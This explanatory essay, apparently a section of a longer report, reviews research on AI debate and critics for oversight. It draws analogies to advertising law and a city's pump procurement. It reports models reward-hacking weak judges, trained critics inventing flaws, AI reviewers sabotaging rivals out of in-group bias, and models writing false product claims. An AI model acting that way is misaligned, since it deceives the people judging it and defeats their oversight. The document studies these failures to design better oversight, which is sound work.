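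The regulator may also have a stake in the result. A government that polices campaign ads may be deciding what voters hear about itself, whereas the jobs of officials who police painkiller ads don't depend on whether Tylenol outsells Anacin. Ohio's seven-member commission had three members from each of the two main parties, which balanced the parties' interests but didn't remove them. Electoral commissioners in Victoria and New South Wales have said they don't want to police campaign ads, as South Australia's commission does, because it could make them look partisan. That has not happened in South Australia, where 85% of voters surveyed after the 2022 election considered the commission impartial, up from 79% in 2018.

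The pump contest resembles an election in some of these respects, but the city has more control over them. It can postpone its decision until the engineer has checked A's objection, write a contract that lets it cancel if the pumps don't perform, and choose who does the checking. If the company that built A also supplied the system that checks objections, B would have the same complaint as a candidate whose opponent had appointed the electoral commissioner.

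## Whether AI critics help judges decide correctly

If no engineer can check A's drought objection, the department head has to judge it from what A and B say about it. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei argued in 2018 that this could work because it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A judge who knows less than either debater could then find the truth by seeing which claims the other debater fails to refute.

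The experiments published by 2024 gave mixed results. Akbir Khan and colleagues gave debaters a text that the judge could not see, and debate beat consultancy. Zachary Kenton and colleagues also used math, coding and logic problems in which a weak AI judge saw everything the debaters saw. On those problems, debate helped less or not at all. So part of the early success probably came from debaters quoting evidence that the judge lacked. Theorists have kept improving the rules of debate. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a version with worst-case guarantees, but such proofs can't show how well a real judge will do.

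### A critic that may agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) is the most detailed recent test of AI critics. An AI model writes an answer, and a critic running on the same model states whether it agrees. Both then give two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model rules the answer right or wrong. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defends its answer alone. Neither the proposer nor the critic has to argue for a position it considers false, whereas many earlier experiments assigned sides.

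The judge saw each problem and answer in full. The problems were 976 programming tasks, where a program must pass hidden tests, and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, where the solver must work out a rule from examples and reproduce a grid exactly.

Accuracy can be a misleading measure here. If 60 of 100 answers are right, a judge who accepts everything is 60% accurate without catching a single mistake. The researchers therefore used macro-F1, which scores the judge separately on right answers and wrong answers and averages the two scores. Each score is

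F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses).

The judge who accepts everything gets 120/160, or 0.75, on right answers and 0 on wrong ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.375.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 16.0% → 8.7% | 3.5% → 3.4% |
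| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 18.3% → 8.3% | 0.8% → 0.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 27.7% → 18.5% | 2.5% → 0.8% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 13.5% → 13.5% | 4.6% → 3.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 13.3% → 14.9% | 10.3% → 7.5% |

The critic helped in the first three pairings, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. The gain in the first pairing shrinks to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt, and the researchers consider this the more reliable estimate. The original prompt had told the judge to distrust the proposer's defense, which made the smaller judge worse at consultancy.

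The last two columns are percentages of all answers, so the fall of 7 to 10 points in the first three rows is larger than it looks. Opus 4.6 got 47 of 119 puzzles wrong. The judge accepted 33 of those wrong answers after hearing only the defense, and 22 after also hearing the critic. That is a big improvement, but the judge still accepted nearly half of the wrong answers.

In the three pairings where the critic helped, the rebuttals made little difference. The judge reached the same verdict on 94% to 99% of problems whether it saw the full debate or only the answer and the critic's opening statement. On the programming tasks, the researchers also tried giving the judge two independent consultants instead of a critic, but the second consultant didn't help. For the pump contest, these results suggest that one good independent review of B's plan may be more useful than a long argument between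 A and B, at least if the reviewer has no reason to lie.

### When the judge can use a critic

According to Elasky and colleagues, a critic helps a judge only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checks the critic's objections instead of accepting them on the critic's word.

Meeting the first condition takes more than a model that is better at checking answers than at producing them. Every model in the experiment was, but this did not predict where debate would help. Debate helped when the critic was better than a judge who saw only the answer, and in the two pairings that failed, the critic had practically no such advantage. When the researchers replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the larger model that had written and criticized the answers, the gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the stronger judge caught more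 mistakes without help.

For the second condition, Claude Opus reviewed samples of the judges' reasoning. In the successful pairings, the judges nearly always did some checking of their own before reaching a correct verdict. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of its correct consultancy verdicts but only 31% of its correct debate verdicts, so hearing from a critic seems to have made it do less of its own checking.

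In one programming task, the correct output for an input of zero was 1, but the program printed 4. The critic pointed to the right input but also got the program's output wrong. The judge then wrote in a table that the program had a special rule for zero, which it did not, and accepted the program with 99% confidence. In a successful case, the critic objected that a program for building trees accepted totals that no tree could have. The judge worked out a small example that neither debater had tried and found that the objection was correct.

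The experiment had only five pairings, and both conditions failed in the same two, so it can't show whether either condition would be enough by itself. No human has checked Claude's labels. The judges in the successful pairings also scored within 3 points of their critics, so they may have relied on the critic more than their reasoning suggests. A judge that checked every objection should have caught more of the critic's mistakes.

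### How often the objections were right

Elasky and colleagues also counted the critics' mistakes, which gives real values for the two objection rates in the earlier Bayes calculation.

| Critic | Objected to wrong answers | Objected to right answers | Objections that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78% | 1% | 97% |
| Opus 4.6 | 49% | 3% | 92% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 73% | 5% | 85% |
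| gpt-oss-120B | 47% | 4% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 63% | 16% | 67% |

These critics missed real flaws more often than they invented them. Opus 4.6 failed to object to half of the wrong answers, usually because it accepted the proposer's account of the puzzle's rule and checked the answer against that. All five critics' objections were informative, even those from the two that didn't help their judges.

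False objections were more common on programming tasks than on puzzles. The researchers think this is because a false claim about a puzzle's rule is hard to make plausible when the examples contradict it, while a false account of what a program does can easily convince a judge who isn't running the program. In one case the critic left out a step when tracing a correct program, then repeated the same faulty trace after the proposer pointed out the mistake. An objection about pumps is probably more like the programming case, since the department head can't check it by running the reservoir.

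However, these critics had the incentives of a separate reviewer with no plan of its own, rather than those of a rival. The instructions for the programming tasks described the exercise as a collaborative review and said that critics would lose if they objected to an answer the judge found correct. Proposer A, by contrast, gains whenever B's plan fails, and a critic trained to win might make far more false objections.

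### People as judges

The department head is a person, and people may respond to criticism differently from AI models. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people. The questions concerned technologies most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. Participants chose between a true statement and a false one, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In the debate condition, they then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one statement, and chose again. In the consultancy condition, they questioned a single copy the researchers had assigned to defend either the true statement or the false one.

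The headline comparison uses 172 of the 507 people.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 92 | 80 |
| Right at first | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.3%) |
| Switched from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Switched from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Right at the end | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.8%) |
| Average confidence | 58 → 68 | 57 → 73 |

Debate corrected many more people than it misled, a statistically significant improvement (p = .028). Consultancy misled about as many people as it corrected.

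Still, the result is weaker than it looks. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, and its final score of 53 right answers out of 92 is not clearly better than guessing. It finished 8.9 points ahead of the consultancy group, but the standard error of that difference is about 7.6 points. The best evidence for debate is therefore that it corrected 19 people and misled 4.

The confidence ratings are this study's closest measure of eroded trust. Confidence rose by 10 points after debate, which suggests that hearing two AI systems contradict each other did not make people give up on finding the truth. It rose even more, by 16 points, after consultancy, in which people heard one-sided advice, though their accuracy did not improve.

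But participants rated their confidence in their own choice, and someone can feel sure of a choice while trusting both debaters less. They also had to pick one of the two statements, whereas the department head can reject all three plans.

Participants were at least right more often when they were confident. When the researchers combined the debate participants with those from the group discussions, 61% of all answers given after a debate were right, compared with 75% of those given with a confidence of 85 or more. The head could therefore postpone the decision whenever a debate leaves them unsure.

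Groups did better than individuals. When the researchers combined people's answers into three-person majority votes, the share of groups that were right rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with one another added nothing. If the city appoints a panel, its members should probably vote before they discuss the debate.

### AI models as judges

Carro and colleagues found no consistent benefit when AI models judged the same debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, narrowly missing statistical significance, and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B's fell significantly, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Other judges barely changed. Many of the models already knew most of the answers, so they had little to learn from a debate but could still be persuaded to abandon a correct answer.

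Weak judges also struggled with debates in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The experiments used 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions, selected because two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. The judges averaged 19.6% without help and 57.0% after reading a separate argument from each model. After a debate they averaged 49.2%, about what they would have scored by picking at random between the two models' answers.

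The researchers had more success when they told the two models to identify the source of their disagreement and let either one change its mind. The judges then averaged 62.1%, mostly because the models nearly always came to agree and the judge accepted their shared answer, whether or not it was right. The judges would have scored 64.6% by always siding with the stronger model in each pair. With stronger judges, debate did about 3 points better than the cooperative procedure.

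These results don't contradict those of Elasky and colleagues as much as they seem to. Jiang and colleagues made each debater defend its first answer to the end, so one of them was always arguing for something false. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, the critic could agree. The pump contest is more like Jiang and colleagues' debate, because A won't concede that B's plan is better if it would lose the contract by doing so. The cooperative procedure also assumes that both models are honestly looking for the answer, which is a strong assumption to make about competitors.

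### Whether criticism sinks sound answers

Several of these studies measure how often a judge rejects a sound answer after hearing criticism. In the three pairings where Elasky and colleagues found a benefit, criticism did not make the judge reject everything. It rejected no more right answers after debate than after consultancy, and it still accepted more answers than were right. In Carro and colleagues' debates, 4 of the 38 people who started with the right answer abandoned it.

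Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, came closer to measuring the downside of criticism itself. They gave high school graduates difficult science and math problems along with AI answers, half of which were wrong. Some people saw only the answer, some also read a case for it, and others read arguments for and against it.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
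|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 61% | 53% |
| The answer and a case for it | 75% | 58% |
| The answer and arguments on both sides | 68% | 47% |

Adding the arguments against an answer made people accept fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. They accepted 7 points fewer right answers than in the one-sided case, but no fewer than when they saw the answer alone. With 25 people in each group, either difference could easily be due to chance. The pattern is plausible, though, and it means the apparent harm from criticism depends on what it is compared with. If B would otherwise have presented its plan unopposed, B will lose some deserved support as well as some undeserved support when it is criticized.

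An older experiment, *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), found a similar trade-off. Second opinions made people less likely to follow wrong advice from an AI model. But people also rejected more right advice, unless they could choose whether to ask for a second opinion and those opinions mostly agreed with the model. This is some reason to let the department head request criticism of a plan instead of sending every objection automatically.

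None of these experiments measures whether judges come to distrust every option and reject them all, which would leave the city with its old pumps. The nearest evidence comes from a trivia tournament in which teams of people answered before seeing suggestions from two AI teammates. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, found that when a team's first answer was wrong and one AI teammate had given the same answer, the team passed up the other AI's correct suggestion 64.5% of the time.

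When advisers disagree, people may therefore stick with what they already have, though not necessarily out of distrust. These teams may have trusted the teammate that agreed with them. The AI teammates also didn't criticize each other. To measure general distrust properly, researchers would have to let judges refuse every option and vary only whether the proposers attack one another.

### Plans without an answer key

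Most tests of AI critics use questions with known answers because, as Carro and colleagues explain, researchers without a known answer can see that a debate changed someone's mind but not whether it improved their judgment. A city choosing a plan for its water supply has no known answer to check against, and it may not learn whether the department head chose well until the next drought.

Even programming tasks can be unreliable for measuring a judge's accuracy. In earlier debates on a popular set of programming problems, Elasky and colleagues found that the judge accepted 90% of the answers marked wrong when it saw a debate, and 30% when it saw only the answer. They attributed this largely to the tasks, and an audit found faults in 646 of the 1,140. One task was to produce a series with one entry for each day in a range, including both end dates. January 1 to January 10 should give 10 entries,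 but the test required 9. Both debaters wrote programs that produced 10, and the judge accepted them, but the test marked them wrong.

The city could easily make this kind of mistake. Suppose it asks for pumps that "keep working in a drought." A can object that B's pumps would stop in the worst drought imaginable, B can reply that they would survive the worst drought on record, and both can be telling the truth. A judge can't settle that argument by checking the facts, because the city never decided which drought the pumps had to withstand.

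A few studies do use open-ended work, but they don't test whether a critic improves the choice between plans. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), reviewers scored research plans for eight projects without hearing from a critic. All four AI reviewers rated AI-written plans about a point higher than human-written ones, while human reviewers showed no such bias. An AI judge could have the same bias if a human engineer entered the pump contest.

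*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) includes a trial in which four people used the same AI-written critique to rate a research paper, giving it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers, who had worked independently, gave it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have anchored the four ratings, meaning that everyone started from its assessment and didn't move far. Four ratings are too few to establish that, and nobody knows which set was closer to the paper's quality. But if critiques do anchor ratings, a panel that reads the same objection to B's plan before forming its own views will lose much of the benefit of having several members.

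When nobody knows which choice is right, evaluators can grade the criticisms instead. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists grade individual criticisms of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals on whether they are correct, important and supported by the evidence. The city's engineers could grade A's objections in the same way, but they would still need a separate test of whether the department head chose better after reading them.

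## How competition changes what AI critics say

The critics that Elasky and colleagues studied seldom invented flaws, but nobody had trained them to win. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 put AI systems closer to the position of proposer A, which gains when a rival loses.

### A critic that earns what the proposer loses

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google DeepMind model on competition math problems. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model learns by trial and error from another model's judgments. Reward hacking happens when the model in training learns to exploit the judging model's mistakes instead of getting better at the task.

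The same model wrote a solution as proposer and criticized it as critic. A weaker model then judged whether the final answer was right. The judge voted eight times. The proposer's score was the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's score was the rest, so if six votes went to the proposer, it got 0.75 and the critic got 0.25. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

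For comparison, they also trained a proposer that faced the judge without a critic, and another that learned directly from the answer key.

| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who also hears a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic recovered 2.1 points, or about 45%, of the 4.7-point gap between the first and last rows. This is a small gain, and the researchers admit that their statistics overstate its certainty because they treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

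The more important results came after the peak. Without a critic, the proposer learned ways of manipulating the judge that had nothing to do with math. One of them appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and the proposer's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. With a critic, the judge stayed about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the proposer kept its accuracy. On a task with no answer key, nobody can see when accuracy has peaked, so it is valuable if training past that point does no harm.

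### Why the critic stopped agreeing

Early in training the critic often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. In some runs the researchers had told it to be an honest broker, confirming correct solutions and objecting only to errors that changed the answer. In others they had told it to present the strongest evidence against the solution. The trained critic behaved the same way under both instructions.

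This happens because of how the critic is rewarded. A critic that knows a solution is right earns nothing if it says so and all eight votes go to the proposer, but it earns 0.125 if it complains about an ambiguity in the problem's wording and changes one vote. The trained critic did learn to quibble about wording, which occasionally won it part of the reward but rarely a majority of the votes.

When a critic objects to nearly everything, a judge learns almost nothing from the fact that it objected, as in the earlier Bayes calculation. The judge in this experiment presumably stayed accurate because it could still check what the objections said. Some of them were good, since the critic also learned to point out steps that the proposer had skipped.

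The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic mostly bluffed, inventing flaws and misreporting what the proposer had written, and it easily swayed the judge. The rules didn't penalize false objections, so the only deterrent was the chance that the judge would recognize them as false.

In a blog post that shares the paper's title, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton defend using a critic that may lie. They compare it to a defense attorney who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty. They can tolerate this because they keep only the proposer's first answer and discard the critic after training, so a false objection does no harm if the proposer still learns to write better solutions. In one experiment that supports their view, the researchers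 told the critic to push a weakened judge toward the wrong verdict. The critic made up errors and the judge accepted them, but the proposer improved about as much as it did with an ordinary critic.

The city can't discard A's objection in this way, because the department head reads it while choosing a plan. Each false objection that persuades the department head may keep the city from getting the best pumps, even if proposers learn from the contest to write better plans in the long run.

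Brown-Cohen and Kenton were also disappointed with their critic, which they had hoped would act like a zealous attorney but which made many superficial attempts to browbeat the judge. Kenton and colleagues also cite a similar experiment by another team, in which the proposer became more accurate while the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. They point out that the other team used easier problems, on which its model had little left to learn.

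### Whether the critic needs training at all

If competition makes critics less honest, the city might prefer a critic that nobody has trained to win. The evidence on whether this would work is contradictory. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that using a critic that did not learn alongside the proposer worked no better than using no critic, and sometimes worse.

The research group Arcadia Alignment came close to the opposite conclusion in 2026, in an experiment that used selection to imitate training. For each of 28 programming, puzzle and proof questions, a model wrote 50 answers, 50 criticisms of each answer and 20 replies to each criticism. The researchers then calculated what would happen if the proposer drew, for example, ten answers and kept the one that did best with the judge. Without a critic, stronger selection on the programming questions produced answers that won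 more often but were less accurate. Adding a critic removed that problem. Selecting the most damaging criticism instead of an ordinary one made no measurable difference on average.

Both findings may be right. A proposer that trains for thousands of steps can learn how a fixed critic behaves, whereas picking the best of ten answers gives it no chance to learn. Arcadia Alignment also says that its sample was too small to detect a modest benefit from a stronger critic.

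One of its examples shows how a winning objection can be partly wrong. The question asked how many steps a random walk needs, on average, to visit every point in a network, and the proposed program used a bad formula. Two critics tested it on three points in a row, with the walk starting in the middle. The program's answer was 6, but the correct answer is 5. The first critic also calculated 6 and insisted without proof that the formula must fail elsewhere. The judge still gave the proposer a 59% chance of being right. The second critic calculated 4 and called the case a counterexample, and the judge put the proposer's chance at zero.

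The correct answer is 5, because the first step always reaches one end and getting from there to the other end takes four more steps on average. So the second critic was right that the program fails on this case but wrong about what it should have printed. Arcadia Alignment counts this as a successful criticism, and it was successful for the purpose of choosing programs. But an engineer who checked only the critic's arithmetic could have rejected a valid objection.

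### When the losing model faces removal

Instructions alone can also change how AI systems argue. In *The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025), four leading models of the time worked on the same task over several rounds and could read one another's proposals. In the competitive version, the researchers told them there would be only one winner and the loser would be removed from the platform. Another AI model rated the proposals for four kinds of behavior. The first five rows below give those ratings, and higher numbers are worse.

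| Persuasive essays, four models | Ordinary debate | Threat of removal | Threat of removal, with a fair judge's comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressiveness toward rivals | 0.14 | 1.17 | 0.62 |
| Boasting | 0.50 | 1.80 | 1.14 |
| Inflammatory tone | 0.24 | 1.62 | 0.93 |
| Flattery | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Average of the four | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |
| Factuality (0 to 1, higher is better) | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |

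Boasting reached the highest level, but aggressiveness grew by the largest factor. The increases were also large when the models wrote research proposals, where aggressiveness rose from 0.06 to 1.59. On search questions with a single right answer, the average rose only from 0.07 to 0.19, and accuracy fell from 24% to 20%. A plan for a city's water supply is probably more like a research proposal, since the models could not settle the argument by finding the answer.

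These ratings do not distinguish fair criticism from unfair criticism. The definition of aggressiveness includes describing a rival's idea as incomplete or inferior, which may be what a judge needs to hear. The fall in factuality is also hard to interpret. The researchers had a model extract each claim and check it with a web search, which can't confirm a claim about what another model wrote two rounds earlier. If the threat made the models talk more about each other, some of their true claims may have received low factuality scores.

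Aggressiveness was lower with ten models than with four on all three tasks, falling from 1.17 to 0.96 on the essays and from 1.59 to 0.90 on the research proposals. This fits the spillover argument that more rivals mean fewer attacks, but the test is rough because the larger group also included models that were less combative to begin with.

In another version, the models voted each round for the worst proposal and eliminated the model that wrote it. The researchers looked for scapegoating, meaning criticism of an opponent to protect oneself. Its rating rose from 0.08 in the first round of the essay task to 0.42 in the third. But the models that survived longest were those that ranked highest on a public leaderboard, so the votes seem to have reflected quality as well as strategy.

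### Reviewers who can mark down a competitor

In *When Reviews Gate Access*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied sabotage that requires no argument, using simulated AI research conferences where every author also reviews competitors' papers. In 90 of these conferences, language models made the decisions for 50 authors over ten rounds. A reviewer could report its honest score for a rival's paper or, in some conferences, a score two levels lower. An audit caught each dishonest score with a probability of 1%, and a reviewer who was caught could not submit anything for two rounds. Some conferences also had two alliances of five authors each, whose members could raise one another's scores.

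| Share of chances to sabotage that reviewers took | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| No alliances in the conference | 12–20% | 10–14% |
| Reviewer outside the alliances | 12–20% | 11–13% |
| Reviewer in an alliance | 75–80% | 30–32% |
| Reviewer in an alliance, told to count only its own papers | 39% | 26% |

Rivalry alone led to sabotage in a minority of cases, perhaps because a reviewer gained so little from it. If 100 papers compete for 27 places, getting an accepted paper rejected frees one place for the 73 rejected ones. If each is equally likely to get it, a reviewer with one rejected paper gains a 1.4% chance of acceptance. This is the spillover problem again, since nearly all the benefit goes to other authors. A reviewer with five allied papers among the 73 gains a 6.8% chance that one of them is accepted, at the same risk of an audit. In the pump contest, eliminating B would leave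 A with only C to beat, so the temptation would be far greater than at a conference.

The gain does not fully explain the sabotage. Allied reviewers still sabotaged outsiders more often after the researchers told them to count only their own papers, so that an alliance no longer made sabotage more profitable. A simple program that always chose the most profitable option showed no such effect. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to in-group bias, which other researchers have also found in language models. If one company supplied both A and C, the two might criticize B more harshly than each other, even without instructions to do so. Brown-Cohen and Kenton raise a related worry about debate, which works only if both sides are really trying to win.

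Sabotage made scores less informative. In the larger simulations, which used such programs instead of language models, it lowered the correlation between a paper's score and its quality by 0.20. But in the DeepSeek conferences without alliances, the accepted papers had a higher total value when the researchers allowed sabotage, perhaps because authors also sat out fewer rounds.

### Shorter objections

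Kenton and colleagues got their good results only after they limited the length of the critic's arguments. In early runs without a limit, its criticisms grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favored long arguments. The proposer's accuracy collapsed, according to Brown-Cohen and Kenton. The researchers then set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs and reduced the critic's reward in proportion to the number of words over the limit. The limits applied only to the text the judge could see, so the critic could still reason at length in private.

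The proposer was about equally accurate under all three limits. With the 150-word limit, the critic became more emphatic and occasionally dominated. The nearest legal equivalent is the cap many courts put on the length of briefs, which restrains both sides without anyone having to decide who is lying.

But a short limit also stops a critic from explaining a subtle error. In 50 words, A could probably say that B's intake is too high, but it would struggle to explain why a combination of silt, evaporation and pump wear will cause trouble in the eighth year.

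Arcadia Alignment noticed another reason for brevity. Its critics could not reason in private, so they often listed several supposed flaws and withdrew them before reaching a real one. By then the judge was likely to doubt the real one too. Limiting each objection to one flaw might help, as long as the critic could choose that flaw in private.

### A right of reply

Kenton and colleagues found that letting the proposer reply to the critic gave no advantage when the judge could reason for itself, but helped with the weakened judge. With the reply, that judge stayed accurate for longer and focused more on the mathematics, and the proposer ended up nearly as accurate as it had been with the stronger judge and no reply. The proposer also learned to answer the critic's bluster with accusations of its own.

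Arcadia Alignment found that replies improved accuracy on programming questions and puzzles but reduced it on proofs written for Lean, a program that checks mathematics. Replies also raised the proposer's chance of winning more on the proofs than on the other tasks, which suggests that some replies persuaded the judge to dismiss valid objections.

Elasky and colleagues, whose critics could agree with the proposer, found that rebuttals made little difference. Together, the experiments suggest that a reply is most useful when the judge is weak and the critic is likely to bluff. That would be the case when a department head who knows little about pumps hears a rival criticize B's plan. But the Lean result suggests that B may use its reply to defend a bad plan, and the head will have trouble telling that from a sound defense of a good one.

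### A referee's comments

Ma and colleagues added a fair judge that scored each proposal after every round and advised the models on how to improve it. On the persuasive essays, its comments reduced the average rating for bad behavior from 1.18 to 0.71 and raised factuality from 0.26 to 0.36, though both were still worse than in the ordinary debate. On the search questions, accuracy fell from 20% to 10% with four models and from 23% to 10% with ten. The researchers think the comments made the models converge too soon and discouraged the guessing that a hard search requires.

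When the researchers used a judge that praised a favorite regardless of quality, the models became somewhat less aggressive but much more prone to flattery. An advertiser or political party that depends on a biased regulator would have a similar reason to please it.

The closest legal counterparts to the fair judge are South Australia's electoral commissioner and the National Advertising Division, since both can intervene while a campaign is running. But they rule on whether a particular claim is acceptable, whereas the fair judge graded proposals for qualities such as detail, feasibility and novelty, and never had to decide whether one model's criticism of another was true. Its success therefore shows that models behave better when someone keeps directing them back to the task, but not that an AI referee could handle A's drought objection.

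### Penalties for false claims

Competition can also make AI systems less honest about themselves. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users, and told the models to stay truthful. Misleading or harmful content became more common in nine of ten comparisons, but some large relative increases were small in absolute terms. Disinformation in one model's social media posts rose by 189%, from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%. In the other model's posts, it fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Misrepresentation in sales pitches rose by about half a percentage point or less.

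The rates were much higher when Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, had language models write product listings in a crowded market. Even with an instruction to be honest, 63% to 80% of the features the models added were false. The researchers therefore designed a penalty for a marketplace that can't check claims and sees only customers' complaints. It lowers a seller's reputation, and with it the seller's sales, by

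c × (1 + 3.6r) × (complaint rate − 7.5%),

where c sets the overall severity and r is the seller's current reputation, from 0 to 1. Nothing happens if the complaint rate is below 7.5%.

The threshold protects honest sellers. Some satisfied customers complain by mistake, so a flat penalty on every complaint would punish truthful sellers too. In the simulation, a strong flat penalty reduced honest sellers' sales by 9%, while the penalty with a threshold did not reduce them. The middle term makes the penalty up to 4.6 times as severe for sellers with the best reputations, because customers check their claims less carefully and so a lie produces fewer complaints. In the earlier condition for deterrence, q × F > G, the rule raises the penalty F where the chance of detection q is low.

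Yet the penalty alone barely changed what the models wrote. They became more honest only when the researchers also inserted a note, after a seller's rating fell, suggesting that the seller reconsider its recent behavior. With that note in memory, the share of false additions fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two. Economists who model deterrence assume that a liar connects the punishment with the lie, which these systems mostly failed to do without prompting. An operator could avoid the need for this connection by building the penalty into training. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the reward overrode even explicit instructions, so a penalty might too.

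The rule works somewhat like the bad publicity that South Australian politicians fear more than a fine. It would be hard to apply to the pump contest, because it needs complaints to be clearly more common when a claim is false, and B would complain about A's objection whether or not it was true. Li and colleagues' two-round suspension is closer to the British ban that kept Phil Woolas out of the House of Commons, because it follows a check of the facts. But they never varied the 1% audit rate in the conferences run by language models, so the experiment can't show how much more honest the reviewers would have been with a higher rate.

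### Paying critics to be right

The laws on false attacks only punish critics for being wrong, but AI developers can also reward them for being right. Kenton and colleagues tried two such rewards, both based on the answer key. A critic rewarded for correctly classifying solutions as right or wrong learned to do so well. A critic rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict learned slowly, perhaps because the judge's votes were too noisy or too hard to change. So a critic may recognize a flaw long before it can convince a weaker judge.

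Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, used a related scheme in which the doubting side assigns each of the proposer's claims a probability of being true. It then loses the squared difference between that probability and the claim's actual truth value, which is 1 if true and 0 if false. If it gives a true claim a 10% chance, it loses 0.81, but if it is unsure and gives 50%, it loses 0.25. The scheme therefore penalizes confident false objections heavily and gives the doubter no reason to quibble with a claim it believes.

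The scheme failed to produce truthful reasoning in Guan and Hou's experiment. They blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training can teach, but they started with a very small model that sometimes failed to give a valid probability, so a larger one might do better. Both approaches also need somebody to establish the truth of at least some claims, which might take years for a water plan.

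### Legal rules without a tested counterpart

The most basic rule in comparative advertising law is that a company can be liable for a false statement about a competitor's product. None of these experiments tests that rule directly. Kenton and colleagues' critic faced no penalty for inventing a flaw beyond the votes it failed to win, and Yang and colleagues penalized sellers for lies about their own products. Li and colleagues did punish reviewers for dishonest scores, but they did not compare different penalties or run the same conference without a penalty.

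The experiments also left out the rules about evidence. No critic had to submit proof before the judge read its objection, as a substantiation rule would require, or tell the judge where to check it, as the European Union requires of some price comparisons. Akbir Khan and colleagues' earlier debates had a partial version, in which software marked quotations that really appeared in the hidden text, but this caught only made-up quotations, not misleading ones. The researchers also didn't test a ban on unrepresentative comparisons, which might have stopped A from mentioning B's purchase price and leaving out the running costs.

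Courts and election officials can also order an advertiser to withdraw or correct a false claim. The experimenters let the judge read every objection, true or false. They did not test whether having an engineer remove false objections first would help, or whether an AI judge that has already read a false objection can disregard it after a correction.
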